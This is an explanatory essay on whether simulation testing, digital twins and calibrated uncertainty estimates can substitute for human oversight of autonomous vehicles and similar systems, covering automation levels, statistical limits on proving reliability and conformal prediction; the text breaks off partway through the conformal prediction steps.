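# Whether simulation and calibrated uncertainty can replace human oversight of highly autonomous systems

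## What human overseers do and what would take their place

People oversee an automated system by watching it, approving what it does, correcting it or stopping it, either on the spot, remotely or afterwards. Pilots have overseen autopilots for about a century, and people now also oversee driverless taxis, diagnostic software in hospitals and software agents that work through long tasks by themselves. As these systems do more of the work, overseers tend to know less about what is happening and have less time to act. Some engineers believe that broad testing in simulation, together with systems that estimate their own uncertainty, can make up for this weaker oversight. Critics reply that these tools fail in the very situations that designers kept a person to handle.

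Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, designed its software to treat a junction with dead traffic lights as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and drivers then go in turn. Sometimes the car also sends a request for a member of staff elsewhere to confirm that this is the safest choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes this arrangement, which produced a backlog of requests during a large power cut in the city in December 2025. When uncertainty remains, autonomous vehicles usually stop by default, as Fortune (2025) reported.

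### From supervisor to remote assistant

What a person has to do at that junction depends on the car's level of autonomy, meaning how much of the task the system does itself and whether someone must be ready to take over. The usual scale for road vehicles is J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automation on all roads and in all conditions). The levels describe the roles that the designers assigned to person and machine, so a car's level is not evidence that the person is doing what they are supposed to do. For example, a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

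At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises at all times. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety regulator, describes the driver's role as "you drive, you monitor". At the junction where the traffic lights have failed, the driver has to notice that they are dark and brake, and may get no warning from the car. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee behind J3016, told SAE International (2021) that Super Cruise, General Motors' Level 2 system, is not guaranteed to alert the driver whenever something goes wrong, which is why a camera checks that the driver is watching.

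A Level 3 system does the whole driving task within its operating domain (the places, conditions and speeds its makers designed it for). The person becomes a standby driver, or "fallback-ready user" in the standard, who may look away but must take over on request. Wendling added that nobody can usefully take over in the middle of an emergency, so the car has to deal with the urgent danger itself and hand over afterwards. It may sometimes be able to pull over without help, but it cannot guarantee this. Wendling gave the example of a failure on a bridge with no shoulder.

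Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 4 system must always be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition, the safest state it can reach alone when it cannot continue, such as a stop at the roadside. The joint edition of the standard, ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), gives an example of each. In the Level 3 example, the user is supposed to respond to a failure, and the car may stop in its lane if they don't. In the Level 4 example, the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition by itself even after a complete loss of power.

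A person in a Level 4 taxi is a passenger, so any human help comes from outside the car, as either remote driving or remote assistance, which are easy to confuse. Wendling described a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. If someone in an operations centre steered it past with a joystick, that would be remote driving, and Wendling would class the vehicle as Level 3. If that person instead sent instructions that the car carried out with its own steering and braking, that would be remote assistance, and the vehicle would stay at Level 4. California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the state's new rules for autonomous vehicles, makes the same distinction. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, while a remote driver brakes, steers and accelerates in real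 time. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department matched both definitions to J3016 after the industry complained that its earlier wording did not fit.

### What an overseer needs, and the four jobs

A useful overseer first needs situational awareness. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* traces the standard definition to a 1995 paper by Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, who divided it into three stages: perceiving the things around one, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. At the junction, perception is seeing that no lamp is lit and that a van is waiting on the left. Comprehension is realising that the signals have failed and that drivers are taking turns. Projection is expecting the van to pull out next. The stages can fail separately, since someone who sees the dark lamps may still think that glare is hiding their light.

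*Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Endsley issued as chief scientist of the US Air Force, describes how automation reduces an overseer's awareness of the situation. Displays often give little feedback about the state of the system, people are poor at watching for long stretches, and they take in less when they receive information passively than when they do the task themselves. This leaves the overseer "out of the loop", slow to notice a problem and then slow to diagnose it. A remote assistant has a further handicap, because the request for help arrives in the middle of a situation the assistant has not been following.

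Awareness is of little use without intervention capacity, which is the time, information, skill, authority and controls a person needs to change the outcome. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reduces this capacity to two requirements: the overseer must understand enough to recognise that action is needed, and must have enough control or causal influence to carry it out. A distracted Level 2 driver fails the first requirement despite having a brake pedal. A remote assistant who understands the junction completely may still fail the second because they cannot brake the vehicle.

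An overseer with awareness and capacity can do four jobs, which are worth separating because a machine may do one well and another hardly at all.

One of an overseer's jobs is to notice errors. For example, the software may have mistaken the dead signal for a working one hidden behind a lorry. Gaube and colleagues point out that whether an overseer notices an error depends on how detectable it is as well as on the overseer's ability.

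Overseers also handle unforeseen situations. Suppose a police officer is waving traffic through the dark junction with a torch, and a fire hose lies across the lane the officer is pointing to. Most automation has been what the US Air Force calls brittle. It works well in the situations its designers programmed it for and needs a person for the rest. People cope with new situations by drawing analogies and keeping the overall purpose in mind, neither of which requires a rule written beforehand.

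Stopping harm in time is a separate job from recognizing it, because a person can see exactly what is wrong and still act too late. Machines have long been better at this in some settings. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters projects possible escape paths, takes control at the last moment when it can still keep the aircraft from hitting the ground, and then returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force lists it as fully autonomous, with no chance for the human to intervene.

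The last job is to answer for the result, which means explaining what happened, accepting blame or liability, and being someone others can hold to account. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the idea of "meaningful human control" to debates about autonomous weapons and define it as the combination of human understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. The combination matters because an organisation can easily assign responsibility to a person who has no means of intervening. Gaube and colleagues warn that such arrangements create only an illusion of human control.

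### The three proposed substitutes

Scenario coverage is the share of situations a system may meet that its tests represent. Engineers can count it by kind of situation or by share of real exposure, and the two counts can differ widely. Suppose engineers describe junctions by five states of the signals, four arrangements for directing traffic by hand, three levels of daylight and four kinds of weather, which makes 240 combinations. If they test 180 of them in simulation, coverage by kind is 75%. If the 60 untested combinations account for one crossing in 10,000, coverage by exposure is 99.99%, but a fleet that makes 500,000 crossings a day will still meet an untested combination about 50 times a day. Neither count includes a fallen power cable across the road if nobody listed it and no car has recorded one. Coverage is meant to take over the overseer's job of handling unforeseen situations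 by having engineers anticipate more of them, and it also lets engineers notice errors before the public meets them.

A digital twin is a model of one particular physical system, kept up to date with data from it. While an ordinary driving simulator models a typical car, a twin of the taxi at the junction would model that taxi, including its worn brake pads, the smear on one camera and the software version installed last night. Engineers can compare the twin's predictions with the real car's measurements and treat a mismatch as a sign of a fault, which is the job of noticing errors. They can also run the twin ahead of real time to check whether the car could stop before the crossing in this rain, which is relevant to stopping harm in time. The weak point is the reality gap, the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the matching real situation. For example, a twin that doesn't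 include the smear will predict a clear view from that camera.

A system's uncertainty is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If well-calibrated software reports 90% confidence that the lamps are dead rather than hidden, it is right at nine in ten of the junctions where it reports that figure. Engineers pair the estimate with a deferral rule, under which the system hands the case to a person or stops if its confidence falls below a set threshold. With a threshold of 95%, it would do so at a junction where it reported 90%. The system is meant to take over the job of detecting its own errors, or at least the cases where errors are likely, and to trigger a stop early enough to prevent harm. But calibration describes a whole set of junctions and does not guarantee that the system is right at any particular one. Its mathematics also assumes that new cases resemble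 those on which engineers checked the figures. A city-wide blackout may break that resemblance, a change known as a distribution shift. When the system defers to a person, that person also needs the same awareness and capacity as before.

Test records, a digital twin and confidence figures cannot be held responsible for a result. A company can produce them after a crash, and they may help to establish who was at fault, but a person or an organisation still has to accept the blame.

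### The argument and the counterargument

The case against replacing oversight with these tools runs as follows.

1. Highly autonomous systems will meet situations that their designers did not foresee.
2. Designers keep people in or near such systems largely to deal with those situations.
3. As autonomy rises, the people lose situational awareness and intervention capacity, so this protection weakens.
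4. Scenario tests, digital twins and uncertainty estimates all come from what somebody thought to model or had already recorded.
5. They are therefore least reliable in the unforeseen situations, where the lost protection was needed most.
6. So they cannot make up for the loss.

The US Air Force supports the early steps of the argument by noting that more complex hardware has more ways to fail, more complex software has more bugs, and adversaries create conditions that no designer considered. But the argument depends mostly on the claim that all three tools share their makers' blind spots, which is open to dispute. New situations usually have familiar parts. For example, a system whose tests never included a blackout may still cross an intersection safely if it treats any unlit signal as a stop. And just as a smoke alarm works without identifying what is burning, a detector can flag unfamiliar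 input without a list of everything unfamiliar.

The argument also contains an internal tension, which is where the counterargument starts. If overseers are as far out of the loop as the third premise holds, they now provide little protection, so a substitute has less to match.

1. A substitute has to match the oversight that people actually give, which may fall well short of what an alert and fully informed person would give.
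2. In highly automated systems that actual oversight is often slow and poorly informed.
3. Many things that engineers cannot know at design time can be measured while the system is running.
4. A system does not have to understand a new situation to be safe in it. It only has to detect that it is near the edge of its competence and reach a minimal risk condition.
5. When an error does get through, engineers can correct it once for every vehicle in the fleet.
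6. So better engineering can make up for lost oversight, at least where safety is concerned.

*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, proposes moving part of the safety assessment from the design stage into the running system. The system would repeatedly estimate the risk in its surroundings and its own current ability. A simple measure of risk is time to collision, the distance to another vehicle divided by the closing speed. A van 30 metres away and closing at 10 metres a second is three seconds from collision. Ability includes how far the system's cameras can see and which components have degraded. The system would then plan within those limits instead of assuming the worst case everywhere. At a junction where the traffic lights have failed, a car with a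 smeared camera would creep forward, while a car with clear cameras could cross at normal speed.

Schneider and colleagues also question Level 3's reliance on a standby driver. Bringing a driver back into the loop takes time, and current sensors may not have the range to provide it, so they consider it cleaner to remove the driver altogether. They acknowledge that no method gives hard evidence that a neural network will behave as intended in every situation, and that nobody has settled which risk factors should define the boundary between safe and unsafe, or how to combine them. They propose surrounding the learned component with other checks, the last of which is a supervisor simple enough for engineers to verify by traditional means.

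The counterargument is weakest on stopping. Stopping at the roadside is safe on most streets, but a car that stops in the middle of a dark junction blocks everyone else, including fire engines, and the bridge without a shoulder has no good place to stop. A system also has to detect the limits of its competence using the same cameras, and often the same learned models, that may be failing. The comparison with actual overseers is fair only if their performance can't be improved, and the US Air Force draws the opposite lesson from the same evidence about people out of the loop. It wants designers to build systems that pass control back and forth between human and machine and keep people actively involved, because people stay more aware under intermediate levels of automation than under full autonomy.

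### Replacing the operator and replacing the judgement

Both arguments concern the person who oversees a system while it is running. People also exercise judgement in design, testing and approval, and they still do so when a vehicle has no driver. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, someone corrects or halts a single output before it does harm. In the systemic layer, developers watch performance over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officials or compliance officers enforce rules and contracts.

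The three substitutes are meant to replace the real-time layer of oversight, but each adds work to the other layers. People must choose the five signal states and four kinds of weather, and decide how large a reality gap is tolerable. Setting the confidence threshold at 95% requires a judgment about how to weigh blocked junctions against collisions, which no calibration method can supply. The manufacturer's staff then assemble the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require manufacturers to prepare a safety case and to test with a safety driver before testing without one.

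Moving judgement from drivers to designers can make it both better and worse. Designers have months instead of seconds to decide, and they can consult colleagues and repeat tests, but they have to imagine a junction that a driver can see. The request for confirmation at dead signals was a design decision that Waymo made as a precaution during early deployment, when its fleet was smaller. After the San Francisco power cut, its engineers began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they would cross more decisively.

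## Statistical arguments about how much testing is enough

Before a company takes the driver out of a car, it needs to know how often the car will fail without one. It can drive the car and count the failures, but serious failures are rare, so a test may well end without any. The engineers then have to work out how much a clean record proves.

### The bound for zero failures

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, and that one mile has no influence on the next. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier the engineers would have to be to see a clean record. By convention they stop believing in luck at 5%, so they look for the value of p at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

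(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n miles without a failure. After 3 million miles without a fatal crash, for example, the limit is one fatal crash per million miles. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of tests of that length would have included at least one fatal crash. The test can't show whether the true rate is far below the limit.

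*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to American roads, where there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven by humans in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet is no worse, engineers would have to drive it about 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If one person died during the test, the engineers would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and if two died, about 578 million.

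Stronger claims require far more miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, because the random error in a count grows only with its square root. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. The table gives the miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for three claims, all at 95% confidence, with the human rate per 100 million miles in brackets.

| Claim about the fleet | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
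|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Testing takes far fewer miles if it counts crashes instead of deaths, as Bishop (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. Bishop reckoned that a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. Seat belts and airbags stop most crashes from killing anyone, and driverless cars will still have them. But the argument assumes that driverless crashes are about as deadly as human ones. A car that rarely crashed could still have a high death rate if it occasionally failed to see a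 stationary lorry at motorway speed.

The human benchmark is also less reliable than it appears. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and it covers every kind of road and vehicle, so a taxi service confined to city streets needs a figure for those streets. In addition, most test cars carry a trained driver who takes over when something looks wrong. Engineers then have to work out whether the car would have crashed by itself, so the failure count depends partly on their modelling.

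### The limits for ultra-high reliability

Software engineers met this problem in aviation long before driverless cars. Assuming a speed of 25 miles an hour, human driving results in about one death every 3.7 million hours. Critical systems on airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, which is about 270 times stricter. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defended this requirement as reasonable because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of any such failure in 30 years. But they doubted that anyone could show that a system met it.

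In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running a single copy until it failed would take more than 1.1 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

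Butler and Finelli then looked for ways to reduce the testing required. Engineers often fix each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, a method called reliability growth modelling. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the aviation target after 23 bugs, but finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years of testing. Running tests faster than real time helps only when a system receives inputs infrequently. A program that receives one input a month could pass in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second, but a flight control system already receives ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can hardly be sped up.

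Littlewood and Strigini explained why testing has diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the ones that remain are hard to find and removing them improves reliability little. In their data from a military-style command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average running time between failures less than fourfold.

They also analyzed the zero-failure problem using Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with the evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a system beforehand and watches it run for t hours without failing should give it even odds of running another t hours without failing. Even odds on a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of observation. An engineer who wants to claim a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must have believed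 something close to that claim before testing.

A design method's good track record supports that belief less than one might expect. If the last n products all succeeded, the same reasoning gives the next one an (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success, so after ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of failure.

Cheap computing now lets engineers simulate very long tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, but argued that the doubt then shifts to whether the testing software feeds the system realistic inputs and judges every output correctly. They also objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. Enough evidence is easier to gather for road vehicles than for airliners,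 because their reliability target is lower and a commercial fleet such as Waymo's accumulates miles far faster than a test fleet, although those miles are driven with members of the public on board.

### Why covering scenarios does not give a failure rate

Most developers prefer to test chosen scenarios rather than wait for them to turn up on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can cover 100% of its scenario types and still not know how often its cars will crash. To find out, it has to multiply the failure rate in each type by that type's share of real driving and add up the results.

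The figures below are invented, but they show how much the weighting matters at the junctions from the earlier example.

| Type of junction | Share of crossings | Chance of a crash per crossing | Crashes per million crossings of all types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working signals | 99.9% | 1 in 10 million | 0.10 |
| Dark signals | 0.09% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09 |
| Officer directing traffic | 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 1.00 |

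The car crashes about 1.2 times in a million crossings, mostly in the rarest type of crossing. If engineers ran 1,000 simulations of each type, they would cover every type on their list, but they would expect about ten crashes in 3,000 runs, which is nearly 3,000 times the real rate. If a power cut then raised the share of dark signals to 20%, the real crash rate would rise about eighteenfold, even with the same software.

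The same difficulty arises within each type. Engineers often use a search algorithm to find the most dangerous versions of a scenario, and the share of those that end in a crash bears little relation to the share on the road. The search is useful for finding faults, but it doesn't measure safety. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A tester could fix hundreds of those faults without making the system noticeably safer.

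Zhao and colleagues also show that scenario testing isn't always better at finding faults that matter. If testers divide their effort equally among the 240 combinations of signals, hand direction, daylight and weather described earlier, a combination that makes up less than 1/240 of real crossings gets more attention than it would in ordinary driving, and a more common one gets less. If the dangerous fault is in a common combination, the testers would do better to sample situations as they occur on the road.

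### Estimating the chance of something new

Exposure weights cover only the types on the list. Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, can be used to gauge how much the list is missing. The chance that the next observation belongs to a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a fleet records 10,000 crossings and 50 types appear just once among them, the chance is about 50/10,000, or 0.5%.

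This works because the next crossing is in much the same position as a crossing removed at random from the record. The removed crossing's type is missing from the other 9,999 only if that type appeared just once in the record, which is true of 50 crossings in 10,000. The next crossing therefore has about the same chance of being a new type.

This partly answers the objection that engineers can test only what they thought of, because they can estimate how often the situations they missed will occur without being able to list them. At a rate of 0.5%, a fleet making 500,000 crossings a day would meet unlisted types about 2,500 times a day. The engineers can then add the new types to their list and drive another 10,000 crossings. If nothing unlisted appears, they can count "a new type" as the failure and use the 3/n bound, which puts the chance of meeting one below 0.03% per crossing.

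The estimate does not measure danger, since a new type may be an oddly shaped trailer or a collapsed bridge. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort their observations, and it assumes that each one is an independent draw from conditions that stay the same. Observations are not independent when a single power cut adds thousands of dark junctions to the record, making the record look thorough even though the fleet has experienced only one blackout. Conditions also change with the seasons, so 10,000 crossings in a dry summer are little help in predicting what the fleet will encounter in the first snow.

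### Getting more evidence from each test

Nearly all of the 275 million miles would be uneventful, so engineers can use importance sampling, which means simulating dangerous events far more often than they happen and then correcting for the difference. Suppose another driver runs a red light in one real crossing in 100,000. The engineers make it happen in one simulated crossing in ten, which is 10,000 times as often, so they count each resulting crash as 1/10,000 of a crash. If a million simulated crossings produce 50 such crashes, the estimated rate is one crash in 200 million real crossings. Ordinary simulation would need about 200 million crossings, on average, to produce one such crash.

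The correction works only if the engineers know how often drivers run red lights. If the true figure is three times higher than they assumed, so is the crash rate. Every hazard must also have some chance of appearing in the simulation, because no weight can correct for an event that never occurs there.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues automated the choice of dangerous events. They trained AI drivers for the surrounding traffic by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. Dangerous moments are so rare that ordinary training would teach these drivers very little. The team therefore cut out the long stretches where everyone behaves as expected and kept moments such as a driver running a red light, according to Mcity, the University of Michigan's centre for testing such vehicles.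 They then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks among simulated traffic in augmented reality.

The method made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. If the same factors applied to road deaths, 275 million miles would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000. Feng and colleagues report that the speed-up introduces no bias, but this is relative to their model of normal traffic, which they built from recordings of real drivers.

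The real-world data for Mcity's simulations come from sensors at junctions in Ann Arbor and Detroit, according to *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023) from CCAT, a research centre that helped to fund the work. Drivers elsewhere may do different dangerous things, or do the same ones more often. The 3/n bound applies to the recordings too. If the sensors record a million crossings in which no driver reverses through the junction, that manoeuvre could still happen up to three times in a million crossings, and the simulation would leave it out.

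#### Counting what engineers already believe

Engineers can also reduce the mileage by using evidence they have before the test starts, such as design reviews and component tests. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires them to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which they can rarely justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, as Zhao and colleagues summarise it, requires only part of that information. Engineers state the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the result for the least favourable complete set of beliefs consistent with them.

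For example, suppose they can defend 90% confidence that their fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the rate is exactly a tenth of the human one and a 10% chance that it is just above the human one. The odds on the safer figure start at 9 to 1. Each clean mile raises them slightly, because a clean mile is a little more likely if the fleet is safe. They reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after about 76 million clean miles. But engineers who can defend only 50% confidence at the start need about 300 million, which is more than the 275 million they would need with no prior belief at all under the standard method. (The two methods attach slightly different meanings to "95%", so the comparison is rough.)

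The result here depends mostly on the prior belief, as Littlewood and Strigini found. Nobody has settled how to turn design reviews and component tests into a figure like 90%, which Zhao and colleagues list as an open problem.

#### Proving safety within a limited domain

Engineers can avoid sampling where they can prove that a system behaves correctly. *Design for Validation*, by Johnson and Butler at NASA, argues that life-critical systems need such mathematical verification, but that it is practical only if designers keep the system simple enough from the start. Proof is therefore better suited to the simple supervisor that Schneider and colleagues propose than to the learned system it supervises.

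A rule for emergency braking shows what such a proof can offer. A car travelling at 10 metres a second with half a second's delay covers 5 metres before it brakes. If it then slows by 5 metres per second every second, it needs another 10 metres to stop. A supervisor that brakes whenever a stationary obstacle comes within 15 metres will therefore always stop the car in time, and engineers can know this without any test driving. On ice, where the car might slow by only 1 metre per second every second, it would need 55 metres in total. The proof is still valid, but it only applies when the car can brake at the assumed rate and the camera sees the obstacle.

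Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that the description may be wrong. In 2011 they added that the tools had improved, but that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false in practice.

### Bounding the reality gap

Simulation makes evidence easy to gather, but that evidence is about the simulator. Engineers can measure the gap between simulation and reality, and some researchers have tried to bound it mathematically.

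Zhao and colleagues propose directly comparing failure rates on the road and in simulation. In their worked example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The engineers will accept the simulator if they can be 95% confident that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but their confidence is only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated runs raises it to about 91%, and the simulator passes only after the engineers improve it. The comparison works because near misses are common. A road sample of any practical size would probably contain no deaths, so a simulator that also produced none would pass even if it were inaccurate.

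Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, let the size of the gap vary with what the machine is doing. They start with simple equations and a detailed simulator for the same small wheeled robot. They place both in many positions, apply each possible command, and record how far the simulator's average result differs from the equations' result. Then they fit a function that lies above all the recorded differences, with a margin for random error and for the positions between those they tried. A controller that works with the equations and can tolerate errors of that size should also work in the simulator.

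An earlier version of the method, which ignored randomness in the simulator, led to 44 collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, while the new version led to none. By the 3/n bound, the new version's collision rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The formal guarantee is weaker, at about 96%, and covers the robot's average path rather than every path it might take.

Despite the paper's title, Sangeerth and colleagues bound the gap between two models. They assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality, and leave measurements on real machines to future work. They also assume that small changes in the robot's position produce only small changes in what it does next, because they need this to draw conclusions about positions between their samples. This assumption is reasonable for wheels and motors but often fails for software, which Littlewood and Strigini gave as one of the main reasons software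 is so hard to validate. For example, a car's software may treat a lamp as dark at one level of glare and as lit at a very slightly higher level.

### What a software update does to the evidence

All these calculations assume a fixed system with one failure rate. Yet developers update their software constantly, and under a strict reading of the zero-failure bound, each update resets the mileage count to zero. If the RAND fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock received a new software version every six weeks, each version would cover about 2.5 million miles. Even if nobody died, the 95% upper limit for that version would be about 119 deaths per 100 million miles, more than a hundred times the human rate.

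Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much harm the new fault might do. This is a reason for strictness even though most updates change little and many fix known faults. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the system for a long time without the fix causing a failure. This complicates the argument that engineers can correct an error once for the whole fleet, because a faulty correction also reaches every vehicle, and any correction weakens the safety evidence gathered before it.

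To count the old version's miles as evidence for the new one, engineers need a reason to believe the new version is no worse. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) offer a way to test this before release. They train the new version in a simulator but judge it only on data from the old version, which already works safely in the real setting.

Importance sampling can also be applied to the machine's own choices. Suppose the old version stops at a dark signal half the time and the new one would stop 80% of the time. Outcomes after the old version stops then count 1.6 times, and outcomes after it drives on count 0.4 times. The weighted results estimate how much harm the new version would do on average, and the engineers release it once the upper confidence limit on that harm falls below a permitted level. A poor simulator can't make the test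 unsafe, but it does make it slower by proposing versions that need more data to pass or that never pass.

A company that tests enough bad versions of a system will also eventually pass one by luck. Tangri and Calliess therefore set a limit on the total probability of error over the system's whole life and divide it among the tests in shrinking shares, so that the sum never exceeds the limit however many updates follow. They tried the method on three standard control tasks, with 20 training runs for each. Its error rate stayed within the set limit, and it improved performance more than the other safe methods did. The "real" setting was a second simulator that they had deliberately made different from the first.

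The guarantee requires a safe first version, independent runs and real-world conditions that don't change. It also requires the old version to have sometimes done what the new one would do, so data from a car that never reverses out of a blocked junction cannot be used to show that an update that makes it do so is safe. Rare harms also still require a lot of data. If the permitted rate is one crash in a million trips and the chance of error is 5%, Tangri and Calliess's formula for the minimum amount of data implies that the old version would have to make about six million trips, on average, before the new one could pass. That is twice what the zero-failure bound requires.

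## What a calibrated uncertainty estimate can and cannot guarantee

Testing can put an upper limit on how often a fleet is likely to fail, but it can't identify the junction where the next failure will happen. Engineers want an uncertainty estimate to identify such places while the car is driving. How far the estimate can replace a person depends on what calibration guarantees, which is less than the word suggests.

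### Calibrated but useless

In symbols, a system is calibrated if, for every confidence c that it reports,

P(the decision is right, given a reported confidence of c) = c

Calibration doesn't require the reported confidence to vary from case to case. Suppose a car's software makes the wrong decision in 0.2% of cases and reports 99.8% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, because 99.8% of its decisions are right. But it reports the same confidence at an empty crossroads as at a junction with a fire hose across the lane. If the car deferred to a human whenever its confidence fell below 99%, it would never defer, and if the threshold were 99.9%, it would defer at every decision.

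Now suppose a more selective system has the same overall error rate. It reports 80% confidence in one decision in a hundred and 99.999% in the rest, and it is right exactly that often in each group. It is also calibrated, but almost all its errors are in the 1% of decisions it marks as doubtful, so a 99% confidence threshold would catch them.

*Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) compares two calibrated weather forecasts, one based only on long-term averages and an ideal one that also uses today's observations. They differ only in the information they use. Calibration does not measure how concentrated the predictions are, which forecasters call sharpness. The usual advice, which *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) credits to Gneiting and colleagues, is to make forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

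Some scores reward both qualities. One is the average squared gap between the reported confidence and the result, counting a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The constant system scores 0.0020 and the selective one 0.0016, where lower is better. The difference is modest, even though only the selective system can decide when to stop. A good overall score can also hide poor calibration in rare cases, so *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) separately checks the calibration of forecasts for extremes.

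### Noise and ignorance

A car's prediction may be uncertain because the outcome is unpredictable or because the software lacks information that somebody else could have. When a van is waiting at a dark junction, even an engineer who had studied every dark junction in the city couldn't be certain whether the driver would pull out. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. The prediction about the fire hose may be uncertain only because the software's training lacked similar examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, and more data or a better-informed observer can reduce it.

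*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) gives a numerical example that separates ignorance from noise. A forecaster who knows only the long-run pattern of some quantity faces a variance (a measure of spread) of 2. A forecaster with all the information anyone could have in advance still faces a variance of 1. Half of the first forecaster's uncertainty was therefore ignorance, and half was noise.

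Engineers can estimate ignorance by training several copies of a model and measuring how much their predictions differ. If five copies each give an 80% chance that the van will wait, their agreement suggests that the uncertainty comes from noise. If four copies give a 100% chance and one gives 0%, the average is still 80%, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the copies. Agreement doesn't rule out ignorance, though, because copies trained on the same recordings may make the same mistake about a scene that none of the recordings contained.

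The distinction affects what the car should do. A remote assistant may well recognise a fire hose, but can't foresee the van driver's choice much better than the car can, so the sensible response to noise is to leave more room or wait. A deferral rule based on a single confidence figure sends both cases to the assistant.

### Split conformal prediction

A neural network's confidence figures are often wrong. Conformal prediction converts them into answers with a guaranteed error rate, whatever model produced them. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains the most widely used form, split conformal prediction. Suppose the car has to predict whether the van will wait, pull out or turn away, and the engineers will tolerate a 10% error rate.

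1. The engineers collect n examples that the model did not see in training and for which they know what happened. Here n is 99.
2. They score each example as one minus the confidence that the model gave to the true outcome. If the model gave 85% to "wait" and the van waited, the score is 0.15. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, or the 90th score. Suppose it is 0.7.
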